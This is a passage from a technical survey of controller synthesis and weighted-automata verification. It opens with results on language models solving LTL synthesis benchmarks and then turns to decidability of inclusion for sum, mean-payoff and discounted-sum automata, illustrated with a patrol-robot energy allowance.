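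The totals are an imperfect comparison with dedicated tools. In Egolf and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5 ran on its provider's hardware, Qwen on an NVIDIA H200 graphics processor and ltlsynt on ordinary processors, so equal time limits did not mean equal computing power. Even so, ltlsynt took 4.6 seconds on average for the benchmarks it solved, and GPT-5 took 107. *Natural Synthesis* also lists GPT-5's earlier result as 229 out of 1,586, although Egolf and colleagues ran it on only 433 benchmarks, which makes the progress since then look larger than it was. *Natural Synthesis* removed names, comments and descriptions from the SYNTCOMP files, but the files are public, so the models' training data may have included the specifications or their solutions. This doesn't affect whether a given circuit is correct, since the model checker covers every execution, but it does affect how far the solve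 rate would carry over to new specifications.

### Proving that no controller exists

A dedicated tool that runs to completion either produces a controller or proves that none exists. A language model with a checker can do the same only if the model produces something the checker can verify. For LTL, either the controller or the environment has a winning strategy with finite memory, so if a formula is unrealisable, some finite circuit plays the environment and defeats every possible controller. *Natural Synthesis* asks the model to decide which side wins and to write that side's circuit. An environment circuit that passes the model checker proves that the formula is unrealisable. Of the 1,392 benchmarks that GPT-5.5 solved at the first attempt, 752 were unrealisable and 640 were realisable.

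If the checker rejects every controller the model proposes, however, that does not show that the formula is unrealisable, because the model may have missed a correct controller. Egolf and colleagues left out unrealisable benchmarks to avoid confusing the models, and their set-up could not establish unrealisability. Even with environment circuits allowed, the loop is not guaranteed to end with a verified answer. The experiment does not determine whether the 119 benchmarks that GPT-5.5 left unsolved after two repairs are realisable. An engineer who needs to know whether a set of requirements conflicts would still want a complete algorithm as a fallback.

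The check has limits when the specification goes beyond plain LTL. *Natural Synthesis* also tried parameterised synthesis, the problem of finding one circuit design that works for any number of clients. Both this problem and verifying a proposed design for every number of clients are undecidable. The models did almost as well on 57 such specifications as on the ordinary ones, but "solved" here means only that the design passed for the parameter values tested, up to the largest one in the competition. For the client detector that value is 27, so a design counted as solved could still fail at 28.

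## Comparing total and average costs: undecidable inclusion of weighted automata

An algorithm can always determine whether a finite system satisfies an LTL formula, but this is no longer true when the specification also assigns costs. Suppose the patrol robot's owner gives it an energy allowance that depends on what happens during a shift. A verifier then has to determine whether the robot's energy use stays within the allowance on every possible sequence of events.

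Let a finite word w record the events of one shift. A weighted automaton R describes the robot, and R(w) is the highest total among its runs on w. A second automaton S describes the allowance, and S(w) is the largest allowance given by any of its runs on w. The robot meets the specification if R(w) ≤ S(w) for every w. Checking this is an inclusion problem. *Expressiveness and Closure Properties for Quantitative Languages* (Chatterjee, Doyen and Henzinger, 2010) applies the same comparison to a motor. One automaton bounds the energy for keeping the motor on, keeping it off and switching between the two. A more detailed automaton adds a "slow" command for switching smoothly, and the comparison checks whether this design ever uses more energy than the first automaton allows.

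Allowances differ in how much an automaton has to guess. In the three allowances below, the letter a stands for a trip to room A and b for a trip to room B.

- The flat tariff grants 3 units for each a and 2 for each b. One state is enough, and each word has one run.
- The emergency tariff grants 5 units per trip if the shift ends with an emergency signal and 3 per trip otherwise. The automaton has to fix the rate at the first trip, before it can know how the shift ends, but only one of its two runs ends in an accepting state.
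- The busiest-room tariff grants one unit for each trip to whichever room the robot visited more often. Here both runs are accepted. One counts the a's, the other counts the b's, and the higher total applies.

Algorithms can compare the robot with any of these three. The comparison can become undecidable when the number of accepting runs grows with the length of the word.

### Sums, averages and extremes

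Emptiness and universality are two standard problems simpler than inclusion. Emptiness is the problem of deciding whether some word has a value of at least v, and universality is the problem of deciding whether every word does. Universality is the special case of inclusion in which the first automaton gives every word the value v.

The table covers nondeterministic automata with different aggregators. Sup is the highest weight on a run, and LimSup and LimInf are the highest and lowest weights that occur infinitely often. The results come from Chatterjee, Doyen and Henzinger, from Almagor and colleagues, and from a summary in *Nested Weighted Automata* (Chatterjee, Henzinger and Otop, 2015).

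| Aggregator | Emptiness | Universality | Inclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sup, LimSup, LimInf | polynomial time | polynomial space | PSPACE-complete |
| Sum, non-negative weights | polynomial time | PSPACE-complete | undecidable |
| Sum, integer weights | polynomial time | undecidable | undecidable |
| Mean payoff | polynomial time | undecidable | undecidable |

Inclusion is decidable for the first row because Sup, LimSup and LimInf return only numbers that appear on the transitions. For each such number v, an ordinary automaton can recognise the words with value at least v, so inclusion reduces to finitely many inclusion checks between ordinary automata.

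A sum can take infinitely many values. But if the weights are non-negative and the threshold v is fixed, an algorithm can stop counting at v, because a total that has reached v cannot fall below it. This makes universality decidable. It doesn't help with inclusion, where the threshold is the other automaton's value and changes from word to word.

### Encoding a counter machine

Daniel Krob proved the undecidability results for sums in 1994. He worked with the tropical semiring, an algebra of the integers and infinity with minimum as its addition and ordinary addition as its multiplication. His proof is algebraic and starts from Hilbert's tenth problem, which asks whether a polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers. Almagor and colleagues later found a direct proof from two-counter machines. A first version appeared in 2011 and the journal version in 2022.

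Their proof treats weights as costs, so the value of a word is the smallest total among its runs. Each word is a claimed record of the machine's computation. The automaton consists of several checkers, and each of its runs uses one of them to test the record for one kind of error. If the record is correct and complete, the word has value 1, because one run totals exactly 1 and no run totals less. If the record contains an error, some run totals 0 or less, so the word's value is at most 0.

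Take this small program:

1. add 1 to x
2. if x = 0, go to line 5, otherwise go to line 3
3. subtract 1 from x
4. go to line 2
5. halt

Its correct record is *inc, go 3, dec, go 2, go 5, halt*. The record shows the line the program goes to after a test but not the value of x, so the automaton has to check the tests by counting.

The **order checker** follows the program line by line at cost 0 and adds 1 for a halt in the right place. If a command is out of order, the total stays at 0 whatever follows. If any letter comes after the halt, the total returns to 0. The checker does not track the counters, so it accepts either outcome of a test.

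The **zero checker** for x starts at 1, subtracts 1 for each increment and adds 1 for each decrement, so its running total is 1 − x. Wherever x is recorded as 0, a run may stop counting and keep its total, which is 1 if the record is correct and at most 0 if it is not.

The **non-zero checker** for x also starts at 1 but counts in the opposite direction, so its running total is 1 + x. Wherever the record lists x as non-zero, a run may subtract 1 and then stop counting, which leaves a total of x. That total is at least 1 if the record is correct at that point and 0 if it is wrong.

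The counter y has two such checkers of its own, making five in all. The proof also assumes that the program empties both counters before it halts. Extra lines at the end of any program can do this without changing whether it halts.

The record *inc, go 5, halt* is false because *go 5* means that x is 0, but x has just been incremented. The order checker does not detect this error, because line 2 can lead to line 5. In the zero checker, the initial +1 and the −1 for the increment cancel, so the run that stops at *go 5* keeps a total of 0. A longer false record goes round the loop a second time although x is already 0. In the non-zero checker, the total is then 1 + 1 − 1, and subtracting 1 at the second *go 3* again gives 0.

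| Record | Order checker | Zero checker for x | Non-zero checker for x | Cost of the word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| inc, go 3, dec, go 2, go 5, halt | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| inc, go 5, halt | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| inc, go 3, dec, go 2, go 3, dec, go 2, go 5, halt | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Each entry is the lowest cost of any run of that checker, and every entry for the two y checkers is 1. No word costs more than 1, because the order checker's cost never exceeds 1. Some word costs exactly 1 if and only if the machine halts, so no algorithm can decide whether every word costs less than 1. A two-letter alphabet is enough, since a short code can replace each command.

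To turn this into the robot's problem, we replace each weight c by 1 − c and take the maximum over runs instead of the minimum. The resulting automaton S has weights 0, 1 and 2, and gives each word an allowance equal to its length minus its original value. If the robot uses exactly one unit of energy per step, it stays within the allowance on every word whose original value was 0 or less, and exceeds it on any word whose original value was 1. The robot therefore exceeds its allowance on some word exactly when the machine halts. Since the robot has only one state and one weight, all of the difficulty comes from the allowance automaton.

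The construction needs nondeterminism. Each run has one running total, which is enough to compare one counter with 0 at one moment. A record can contain any number of tests, so the automaton uses a separate run for each. Taking the minimum cost over these runs combines all the tests into the single condition that none of them fails. A deterministic automaton has only one run on each word, and so only one total.

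### From totals to long-run averages

No finite part of an infinite word affects its mean payoff, so the single unit that marks a correct record doesn't change it. The encoding therefore doesn't carry over directly, and in August 2010 Chatterjee, Doyen and Henzinger still listed the decidability of inclusion for mean-payoff automata as unknown.

The answer came from game theory in the same year, when Aldric Degorre and co-authors proved undecidability for mean-payoff games with imperfect information, in which a player cannot fully observe the position. In *Mean-Payoff Automaton Expressions*, Chatterjee, Doyen and colleagues (2010) derived from this that universality, inclusion and equivalence are all undecidable for nondeterministic mean-payoff automata. The connection is easiest to see when the player observes nothing and must commit to a sequence of actions in advance, which amounts to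 choosing a word. The opponent then picks the run by making every nondeterministic choice. If the player can guarantee a win, every run on the chosen word stays below the threshold, so the word is a counterexample to universality.

Repeating the record also gives the result. Almagor and colleagues add a reset letter that sends finished runs back to the start, so that n copies of a correct record cost n. They use this to prove that no algorithm can decide whether an automaton's costs are bounded above. If a correct record has m letters, repeating it forever with a reset after each copy gives an average cost of 1/(m + 1). If the machine never halts and averages are defined as lower limits, no word has an average above 0. Undecidability holds even for mean-payoff automata whose only weights are 0 and 1.

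### Specifications that an algorithm can still compare

The flat tariff is easy to check because S is deterministic. An algorithm can run R and S together on the same word and give each joint transition the robot's weight minus the allowance's weight. The robot overspends on some word exactly when some accepting path through this product has a positive total, which standard shortest-path methods decide in polynomial time. For mean payoff, the algorithm looks for a reachable cycle with a positive average. R may be nondeterministic in both cases. If S is nondeterministic, the method no longer works, because subtracting S's weights makes the product select the lowest allowance for a word instead of the highest.

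The emergency tariff has no deterministic automaton, but subtraction still works for it. Filiot, Gentilini and Raskin (2015), in *Quantitative Languages Defined by Functional Automata*, call an automaton functional if all accepting runs on the same word have the same value. Unambiguous automata, which have at most one accepting run per word, are a special case. The product can therefore follow any accepting run of a functional automaton. Filiot and colleagues proved that inclusion and equivalence are decidable for functional automata with sums, averages, discounted sums, and ratios of rewards to costs. For the first three, an engineer can test in polynomial time whether a given automaton is functional, and so know in advance whether the method applies.

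This helps with verification but much less with synthesis. In the synthesis game that Filiot and colleagues studied, a controller and its environment take turns choosing letters, and the controller wins if the finished word's value is above a threshold. Whether the controller can guarantee a win is undecidable for functional automata with sums, averages or ratios, but decidable for deterministic ones. A controller under the emergency tariff would have to use energy before the applicable rate was known.

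Functional automata cannot express the busiest-room tariff, since its two accepting runs usually have different totals. The next larger class allows up to a fixed number of accepting runs per word. *Decidable Weighted Expressions with Presburger Combinators* (Filiot, Mazzocchi and Raskin, 2017) reports that comparison remains decidable for this class but becomes undecidable once the number of runs can grow linearly with the word's length. The checkers in the counter-machine reduction are just outside the decidable class, as each has one main run and at most one more for each test in the record.

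Inclusion is decidable for automata over a single letter, according to a result by Stéphane Gaubert that *Representing One Letter Weighted Automata Over the Tropical Semiring* (2026) builds on. Every such automaton is equivalent to a finite union of deterministic ones, so a fixed number of runs is always enough. An allowance that depends only on the length of the shift falls under this single-letter case.

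Filiot, Mazzocchi and Raskin also define expressions that combine the values of several unambiguous automata. The combining function can be any function definable in Presburger arithmetic, the theory of whole numbers with addition but no multiplication. Such functions include minimum, maximum and difference. An expression can therefore grant the robot one unit for each trip to the *less* visited room, which no automaton that takes the value of its highest run can do. Emptiness, universality and comparison are PSPACE-complete for these expressions.

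The method works because the component automata read the word side by side and produce a list of totals. The possible lists form a semilinear set, which is a finite union of sets, each made up of a starting point plus whole-number multiples of fixed steps. Questions about such sets are decidable. The method fails if an expression may cut the word into pieces, evaluate each piece and add up the results. Two operations that cut the same word in different places can compare neighbouring steps of a counter machine, which makes the problem undecidable again. Filiot and colleagues restore decidability by requiring the cuts to be synchronised.

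For infinite words, Chatterjee, Doyen and colleagues defined mean-payoff automaton expressions, which combine deterministic mean-payoff automata by maximum, minimum and sum. Their algorithm computes all combinations of averages that the component automata can have on the same word. Words that eventually repeat do not produce all of these combinations. For example, if one automaton measures the long-run share of a's and another the share of b's, the two shares add up to 1 on every such word. But if blocks of a's and b's alternate, and the length of each block is the square of the total length before it, each share repeatedly drops close to 0, so both lower limits are 0. The algorithm must also include such combinations, so in this example it computes a triangle instead of a line segment.

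Every standard question is decidable for these expressions. The original algorithm needed quadruply exponential time, but Filiot, Mazzocchi and Raskin cite a later result that lowers the complexity to PSPACE. The method also computes the largest difference between the values of two expressions over all words. A verifier can therefore report how far the robot's average use may exceed the allowance, which is useful if a small excess is acceptable.

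### Deciding whether the guessing is necessary

Deterministic automata are easy to compare, so it would help to know whether a given nondeterministic automaton has a deterministic equivalent. Mehryar Mohri raised this question for tropical (min-plus) automata in the 1990s. It stayed open for about thirty years, until Almagor, Arbel and Sheinvald (2025) proved it decidable in *Determinization of Min-Plus Weighted Automata is Decidable*.

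Whether a weighted automaton has a deterministic equivalent depends on the gap between competing runs. Consider an automaton that counts the a's in one run and the b's in another, and takes the lower total. After n a's, the first run's total is n and the second's is 0. If n + 1 b's follow, the first run has the lower total. A deterministic automaton would have to remember n, which is impossible with finitely many states. A deterministic equivalent exists if and only if, for some bound B, a run whose total is more than B above the lowest can never have the lowest total later. A deterministic automaton can then drop such runs and store the remaining differences in its state.

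The hard part is recognising that no such bound exists. The natural approach of repeating part of a word with a large gap can fail to increase the gap, because lower-weight runs can replace the one whose weight is supposed to stay high. Almagor, Arbel and Sheinvald give a three-state automaton in which the word ba·b²a·b³a·b⁴a·b⁵a has a gap of 5. The shortest way to raise the gap to 6 is to add six b's and an a. Each further increase needs a longer block, so repeating one fixed block soon stops working.

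The 2025 algorithm runs two searches in parallel. One goes through all deterministic automata and tests each for equivalence with the given automaton, which is decidable when one of the two is deterministic. The other looks for a finite certificate that the gaps are unbounded. One search must eventually succeed, but the proof gives no limit on how long this takes. The follow-up *A Complexity Bound for Determinisation of Min-Plus Weighted Automata* (Almagor, Arbel and Sheinvald, 2026) derives a computable limit on B, so it is enough to check for gaps above that limit. The resulting running time is primitive recursive but grows faster than any fixed tower of exponentials. The best known lower bound is PSPACE-hardness, so the true complexity could be far lower.

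A second positive result, *Unambiguisability and Register Minimisation of Min-Plus Models* (Almagor, Arbel and Sheinvald, 2026), followed in December 2025. It proves that it is decidable whether a tropical automaton has an unambiguous equivalent. The test again uses gaps, but a gap counts only if both runs can go on to be accepted on the same word. In the emergency tariff, the two runs drift apart by 2 units per trip, which rules out a deterministic automaton, but they are never both accepted, so the gap does not rule out an unambiguous one. The proof reduces the question to determinisability with an exponential increase in size, so the same enormous upper bound applies.

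Their third result is an undecidability result about cost register automata, which have deterministic control and a fixed number of registers updated by addition and minimum. These machines compute the same functions as weighted automata, and the number of registers corresponds to the number of states that a weighted automaton can be in at the same time. Deciding whether one register is enough is therefore the determinisability question, which is decidable. It is undecidable whether a machine with seven registers has an equivalent with six, and the same holds for removing one register from any larger fixed number. The cases in between are open. It is also unknown whether an algorithm can decide if an automaton has an equivalent with at most two accepting runs per word.

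These results suggest that the robot's owner could test whether the allowance has an unambiguous equivalent, construct it, and subtract. The known running times rule this out as a general method. If the allowance has no unambiguous equivalent, the original question also stays open, since the busiest-room tariff has none and is still comparable.

### Response times and nested automata

Some natural requirements need more than one level of counting. Suppose people call the robot and the owner wants to limit the average time until it arrives. A mean-payoff automaton cannot measure this, because its value never exceeds its largest weight, while an average response time can be arbitrarily large.

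The nested weighted automata of Chatterjee and colleagues solve this by having a main automaton start a small automaton at each call. The small automaton counts the steps until the robot arrives and returns the count, and the main automaton averages the returned counts. Many small automata can be active at once. If n people call from one floor and n from another before the robot reaches anyone, 2n counts are in progress.

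An algorithm can decide in exponential space whether some behaviour has an average response time of at most a given number. The same holds whenever the main automaton takes an average and the small automata add up non-negative weights. If the small automata have a fixed total size, as they do for response times, the problem has the same complexity as for ordinary automata.

In this setting, emptiness can be undecidable even if every automaton is deterministic. This happens when the small automata add up integers that may be negative and the main automaton returns the highest result. The counter-machine reduction used nondeterminism to get a separate run for each test. Here, the main automaton can start a separate counter for each test, which has the same effect.

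### Which checks need general inclusion

The form of a counterexample helps show whether undecidability affects a practical check. If a counterexample is a word together with one run, an algorithm can search for both at once, and the problem is a form of emptiness. If it is a word on which *every* run of some automaton must fail, the problem is a form of universality or inclusion.

| Check | Counterexample | Difficulty |
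|---|---|---|
| The robot never exceeds a fixed total or average | a word and one expensive run | polynomial time |
| The robot never exceeds a deterministic tariff | a word and one expensive run | polynomial time |
| A deterministic controller never uses more than twice the energy of the best plan in hindsight | a word and one much cheaper plan | polynomial time |
| Every list of errands has some plan within a fixed total budget | a list for which every plan is too expensive | PSPACE-complete |
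| Every endless list of errands has some plan within a fixed average budget | a list for which every plan is too expensive | undecidable |
| On every list, the best plan of a new fleet is at least as cheap as that of the old one | a list on which every new plan costs more than some old plan | undecidable |

The costs in the table are non-negative. The first three rows cover much of everyday verification. The third is a typical question about on-line algorithms, which must act without knowing future inputs, and Almagor, Boker and Kupferman list it among the uses of weighted automata. Engineers may also want to compare two designs, such as the two motor prototypes in Bansal's example. If the commands so far determine each motor's energy use, both automata are deterministic, and the comparison takes polynomial time.

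Exact targets are harder than limits. For a deterministic automaton, we can decide whether some shift uses *exactly* 100 units, but the general problem is NP-complete when weights and targets are written in binary, because it includes the problem of choosing numbers from a list that add up to a given sum. For nondeterministic automata with integer weights, it is undecidable.

When an allowance is nondeterministic, a verifier can often use a stricter check that requires the robot to log which of the allowance's options it is claiming at every step. The log becomes part of the word and determines each of the allowance automaton's choices, which makes the automaton deterministic. Passing this check guarantees that the robot stays within the original allowance on every behaviour, but a robot that stays within the allowance can still fail by claiming the wrong option at some step. Under the emergency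 tariff, for example, the robot would have to declare its rate at the first trip, even though which rate is valid depends on how the shift ends.

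## Comparing discounted sums: where decidability is still open

Discounting is the standard way to value future rewards in reinforcement learning. The owner of the patrol robot can discount the energy allowance too, so that early use counts more than late use. The verification problem is still one of inclusion, but both values are now discounted sums with a factor λ, usually over infinite words.

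Krob's undecidability theorem for plain sums does not carry over to discounted sums, because the counter-machine proof needs each decrement to cancel an earlier increment, and discounting gives the later step less weight. If the discount factor λ is 1/n for a whole number n ≥ 2, inclusion is decidable and PSPACE-complete. For all other rational factors, including 0.9 and 0.99, typical choices in reinforcement learning, decidability is open. The largest factor of the form 1/n is 1/2, under which a reward ten steps away keeps less than a thousandth of its value.

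### Which discounted comparisons are decidable

Discount factors of the form 1/n are easier because a deterministic automaton can track all competing runs. Suppose one run is ahead of another by Δ after k steps. The next weight is multiplied by λᵏ, so the run that is behind must make up a gap of Δ/λᵏ in later weights. If the next weights differ by δ, the new gap is (gap + δ)/λ. With whole-number weights and λ = 1/n, the gap is always a whole number. Because weights are bounded, a run can only make up a gap below some fixed bound. Only finitely many whole-number gaps lie within that bound, so the automaton can drop runs that are too far behind to catch up and store the rest, as in the min-plus case. With λ = 2/3, each step multiplies the gap by 3/2 and can add another factor of 2 to its denominator, so infinitely many gaps may occur within the same bound.

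The argument holds only if every run can continue on every letter. This fails for the emergency tariff, because a run that guessed the wrong rate ends without being accepted, and the other run then determines the value, however far behind it was. With λ = 1/2, a deterministic automaton would have to raise the total by at least 2 on a final emergency signal, which is impossible because the last letter of a long shift has almost no weight. *Determinization of Integral Discounted-Sum Automata is Decidable* (2023) proves that an algorithm can recognise such cases when λ = 1/n.

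*Discounted-Sum Automata with Multiple Discount Factors* (2023) credits Suguman Bansal, Swarat Chaudhuri and Moshe Vardi with proving that inclusion is PSPACE-hard. It extends the result to universality and equivalence by reducing from the problem of whether an ordinary nondeterministic automaton accepts every word.

Boker and Hefetz (2023), in *On the Comparison of Discounted-Sum Automata with Multiple Discount Factors*, settled several neighbouring cases.

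| Robot | Allowance | Discount factors | Inclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| nondeterministic | nondeterministic | the same 1/n for both | PSPACE-complete |
| nondeterministic | nondeterministic | 1/m for one, 1/n for the other | decidable |
| nondeterministic | deterministic | any rational factor for each | decidable |
| nondeterministic | nondeterministic | the same rational factor, such as 2/3 | open |
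| deterministic | nondeterministic | different factors on different transitions, all of the form 1/n | undecidable |

Two different discount factors are manageable because, after a computable number of steps, the automaton that discounts faster has too little weight left to compensate for a single bad transition of the other. The algorithm therefore explores both automata together up to that point, then optimises the slower-discounting one first and uses the other only to break ties.

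The undecidability proof relies on a kind of cancellation that discounting normally prevents. If each transition has weight (m − 1)/m and divides all later weights by its divisor m, then transitions with divisors m₁, …, mₖ give a total of 1 − 1/(m₁·…·mₖ), whatever their order. Boker and Hefetz let one automaton use the divisor 5 for each increment of a counter and 4 for each decrement, while a run of the other automaton swaps the two. The products are equal exactly when the recorded computation contains as many increments as decrements, which means the counter is 0. This is enough to simulate a two-counter machine.

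### Hitting a target exactly

The open row of the table contains the target discounted-sum problem, which can be stated without automata. Given a rational factor λ, a finite set of integers and a rational target t, does some infinite sequence d₀d₁d₂… of these integers satisfy d₀ + λd₁ + λ²d₂ + … = t? Jean-François Raskin raised the problem while studying discounted-sum automata, according to *The Target Discounted-Sum Problem* (Boker, Henzinger and Otop, 2025), a revised version of a 2015 paper.

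The natural approach is to choose one digit at a time and compute what the rest of the sequence has to contribute. If the current target is t and the next digit is d, the remaining target is

t′ = (t − d)/λ.

A branch fails when t′ is smaller or larger than any discounted sum of the digits.

With digits 0 and 1 and λ = 1/2, the possible sums run from 0 to 2. If the target is 1, choosing 1 as the first digit leaves a target of 0, which only zeros can reach, and choosing 0 leaves a target of 2, which only ones can reach. The remaining targets stay in {0, 1, 2}, so a finite search finds both solutions, 1000… and 0111….

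With λ = 2/3, the possible sums run from 0 to 3. Choosing 1 again leaves a target of 0, which solves the problem. Choosing 0 leaves 3/2, from which the digits 0 and 1 lead to 9/4 and 3/4. The next targets within range are 15/8 and 9/8. Once the target is a fraction with an odd numerator and an even denominator, every further step doubles the denominator. No target can then recur, so a search that relies on a repeated target to stop will run forever on this branch.

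The case λ = 2/3 is still decidable, because every target between 0 and 3 has a solution. A simple rule finds one by choosing 1 if the remaining target is at least 1 and 0 otherwise, which keeps the new target between 0 and 3. Starting from 3/2, the rule produces 1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, … and never settles into a repeating pattern. Boker, Henzinger and Otop show that for every λ ≥ 1/2, a target has a solution if and only if it lies between the smallest and largest possible sums.

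When λ is below 1/2, some targets in this range cannot be reached. With λ = 2/5 and the digits 0 and 1, the sums lie between 0 and 5/3. A sequence that starts with 0 sums to at most 2/3, and one that starts with 1 sums to at least 1. Targets strictly between 2/3 and 1 therefore have no solution, and every other target in the range allows only one first digit. The search follows a single path, which can develop in three ways.

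- The target 25/21 leads to 10/21 and back to 25/21, so the solution is 1010….
- The target 1/2 leads to 5/4, 5/8, 25/16 and so on. After twelve steps it reaches 6445/8192, about 0.79, which is between 2/3 and 1, so it has no solution.
- The remaining targets might go on for ever without repeating or becoming impossible. The target would then have a solution, but no finite part of the search would confirm it.

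Nobody knows whether the last case occurs for any rational target when λ = 2/5. If it never does, the search always ends and the target problem is decidable for this factor. Geometrically, the problem is to decide whether a given rational number remains after removing the middle fifth of an interval, then the middle fifth of each remaining piece, and so on forever. For the standard Cantor set, which is formed by removing middle thirds, the factor is 1/3 and the answer is easy to compute.

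Boker, Henzinger and Otop solve several restricted versions in PSPACE. One is the case λ = 1/n, where the denominators cannot grow. Another allows only eventually periodic solutions, which have a finite beginning followed by a block that repeats for ever. For λ = 2/5 and the target 1/2, the growing denominators rule out such a solution at the first step, but the search takes eleven more steps to rule out all solutions. Boker, Henzinger and Otop also solve the problem for finite sequences. This settles strict inclusion for functional automata on finite words, which Filiot and colleagues had left open after solving the non-strict version.

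### From targets to inclusion

A small automaton that reads infinite sequences of zeros and ones reduces the target problem to a question about allowances. It has two runs on each sequence. On the digit d, one run receives the weight d − t(1 − λ) and the other receives its negative. The subtracted terms have discounted sum t, so on a sequence with discounted sum s, the runs are worth s − t and t − s. The higher value is the distance between s and t, which is positive for every sequence if and only if no sequence has discounted sum t. An algorithm that decides whether a robot using no energy always stays *strictly* below its allowance would therefore solve the target problem.

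The target problem is easy for λ ≥ 1/2, but this does not make inclusion easy, because automata can also restrict which digits count. If an automaton ignores every second digit, the factor 2/3 effectively becomes 4/9, which is below 1/2. With λ = 0.9, counting only every seventh digit gives an effective factor of about 0.478. Inclusion for 0.9 is therefore at least as hard as an unsolved target problem.

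In the other direction, the connection is only partial. If a target has no solution with the weights of a given automaton, the search for one ends after some number of steps H, when every sequence of weights is certain to finish above the target or certain to finish below it. An algorithm can therefore decide universality with that target as the threshold by checking the first H letters of every word. If some sequence can hit the target exactly, this method fails, and a solution to the target problem would not by itself show how to decide universality.

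### Comparator and categorizer automata

For λ = 1/n, the remaining targets can serve as the states of a comparator automaton. This is a deterministic Büchi automaton that reads an infinite sequence of bounded integers and accepts if its discounted sum has a given relation to a threshold, such as "less than" or "equal to". In the example with λ = 1/2 and target 1, five states are enough: the targets 0, 1 and 2, one state for "the sum will be too small" and one for "the sum will be too large". A sequence hits the target if its run never enters either of the last two states.

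Bansal, Chaudhuri and Vardi proved that such automata exist for every rational threshold if and only if 1/λ is a whole number. In the example with λ = 2/3 and target 3/2, where 1/λ is not a whole number, some sequence has the target sum, but no eventually periodic sequence does. Every non-empty omega-regular property contains an eventually periodic word, so no finite automaton can recognise the set of sequences whose sum is 3/2.

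Comparators replace numerical calculation with standard automata constructions. To check inclusion, an algorithm runs the robot and the allowance together, feeds the differences between their weights to a comparator, and looks for a run of the robot that exceeds every run of the allowance. Bansal implemented this approach in two tools, QuIP and QuIPFly, and reports that it is more efficient and scales better than DetLP, which determinises the automata and then uses linear programming. A finite prefix is always enough to show that one sum exceeds another, so QuIPFly can use simpler automata than general Büchi conditions require. For λ between 1/2 and 1, the thesis gives an anytime algorithm that approximates the sums from below and above to a chosen precision. This algorithm can find a clear violation but cannot distinguish an exact tie from a tiny excess.

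A single threshold is often too coarse. An owner who distinguishes between losses, moderate gains and large gains needs to know which of n intervals contains the discounted sum. Running one comparator for each boundary gives a number of states exponential in n. *Categorizer Automata for Discounted-Sum Payoffs* (Bertrand, Ghorpade and colleagues, August 2026) reduces this to linear in n.

The construction uses the fact that the remaining targets for different boundaries move apart at a known rate. With λ = 1/2, digits 0 and 1, and boundaries 1 and 3/2, the two remaining targets differ by 2ᵏ/2 after k digits. After three digits they differ by 4, while the possible sums span only 2, so at most one boundary can still be undecided. In general, a logarithmic number of digits is enough. Until then, the automaton stores one remaining target and the number of digits read, from which it can calculate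 the other targets. After that, it needs to track only the boundary that is still undecided.

### Planning for a threshold

Reinforcement learning usually aims to maximise the *expected* discounted sum, which linear programming can do in polynomial time. Requiring the sum to reach a threshold can lead to a different choice. With discount factor λ = 1/2, a steady reward of 1 gives a sum of 2. A coin toss between 0 for ever and 3 for ever gives a sum of 0 or 6, with an average of 3. Someone who needs a sum of at least 2 should take the steady reward, because the coin toss fails half the time.

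For λ = 1/n, categorizer automata solve such problems exactly. Each interval gets a utility, and the product of the MDP and the automaton turns "the sum lies in this interval" into a Büchi condition. Known methods for MDPs then find a finite-memory policy with the highest expected utility. If the utility varies gradually within each interval, dividing the intervals further gives a policy within any chosen ε of the optimum.

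Both algorithms are pseudo-polynomial, meaning they run in time polynomial in the *values* of the input numbers, such as rewards and denominators, and not in their lengths. A reward of a million has seven digits but can add millions of states. Bertrand and colleagues show that a fully polynomial algorithm is unlikely, because the problem is PSPACE-hard even for λ = 1/2 and three intervals with whole-number boundaries.

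The proof uses a game against chance with numbers k₁, …, k_N and a target T. The agent chooses whether to add k₁, a coin flip determines whether k₂ is added, the agent chooses whether to add k₃, and so on. Deciding whether the agent can reach exactly T for every outcome of the coin flips is PSPACE-complete. The MDP encodes the game by multiplying the reward at step i by 2ⁱ⁻¹, which cancels the discounting, so the discounted sum equals the total of the numbers added. The agent receives utility 1 if this sum is T and 0 otherwise.

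### When chance chooses the sequence

Categorizer automata do not exist in general for factors such as 0.9, so exact thresholds need another method there. Bertrand, Ghorpade and colleagues (September 2026) found one for a random version of the target problem. The stochastic target discounted-sum problem is to determine how likely a finite Markov chain (an MDP without choices), with an integer on each transition, is to produce a sequence with discounted sum t. This problem is solvable for every rational λ, but the deterministic version, deciding whether some sequence has discounted sum t, is still open.

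The solution separates sequences by whether they have finitely or infinitely many different suffix sums, which are the discounted sums of what remains after each step. If a sequence hits the target, its suffix sums are the remaining targets from the search above. Every eventually periodic sequence has finitely many different suffix sums, while the sequence for λ = 2/3 and target 3/2 has infinitely many. The main theorem is that a finite Markov chain has probability 0 of producing a sequence that hits the target and has infinitely many different suffix sums.

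The proof begins with a strongly connected chain, in which every state can reach every other. It shows that if the chain's discounted sum equals t with positive probability, then every path from its initial state has discounted sum t.

1. For each state, consider the value that the discounted sum is most likely to take. Such a value exists if any value has positive probability, because at most 1/c values can each have probability c or more. Let p be the highest of these probabilities over all states.
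2. Suppose the chain is in a state where the value v has probability p. This probability is an average over the possible next steps of the probability of hitting the remaining target. None of the terms exceeds p, so all of them equal p. The same holds after any number of steps. Since every state is reachable, each state has a value with probability p.
3. Suppose some path from the initial state has a different sum v′. After n steps along this path, the remaining targets for v and v′ differ by |v − v′|/λⁿ, which grows without bound.
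4. Both remaining targets are nevertheless sums of actual paths from the same state. The path itself attains one, and the other has probability p > 0. Two such sums can differ by at most (M − m)/(1 − λ), where M and m are the largest and smallest integers on the transitions. This is a contradiction, so all paths have the same sum, which must be t.

In such a chain, the suffix sum depends only on the current state, and there are finitely many states, so there are finitely many suffix sums. With probability 1, any finite Markov chain eventually enters a strongly connected part that it never leaves. The steps before then add only finitely many suffix sums, so the theorem holds for all finite chains.

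The proof also shows that the sum can hit a value exactly with positive probability only if chance stops affecting the sum at some point. For example, a robot might choose between two doors at random forever but use the same energy at both. Bertrand and colleagues use this to test in polynomial time whether *any* value has positive probability, by looking for a state in a final component from which the smallest and largest possible sums are equal.

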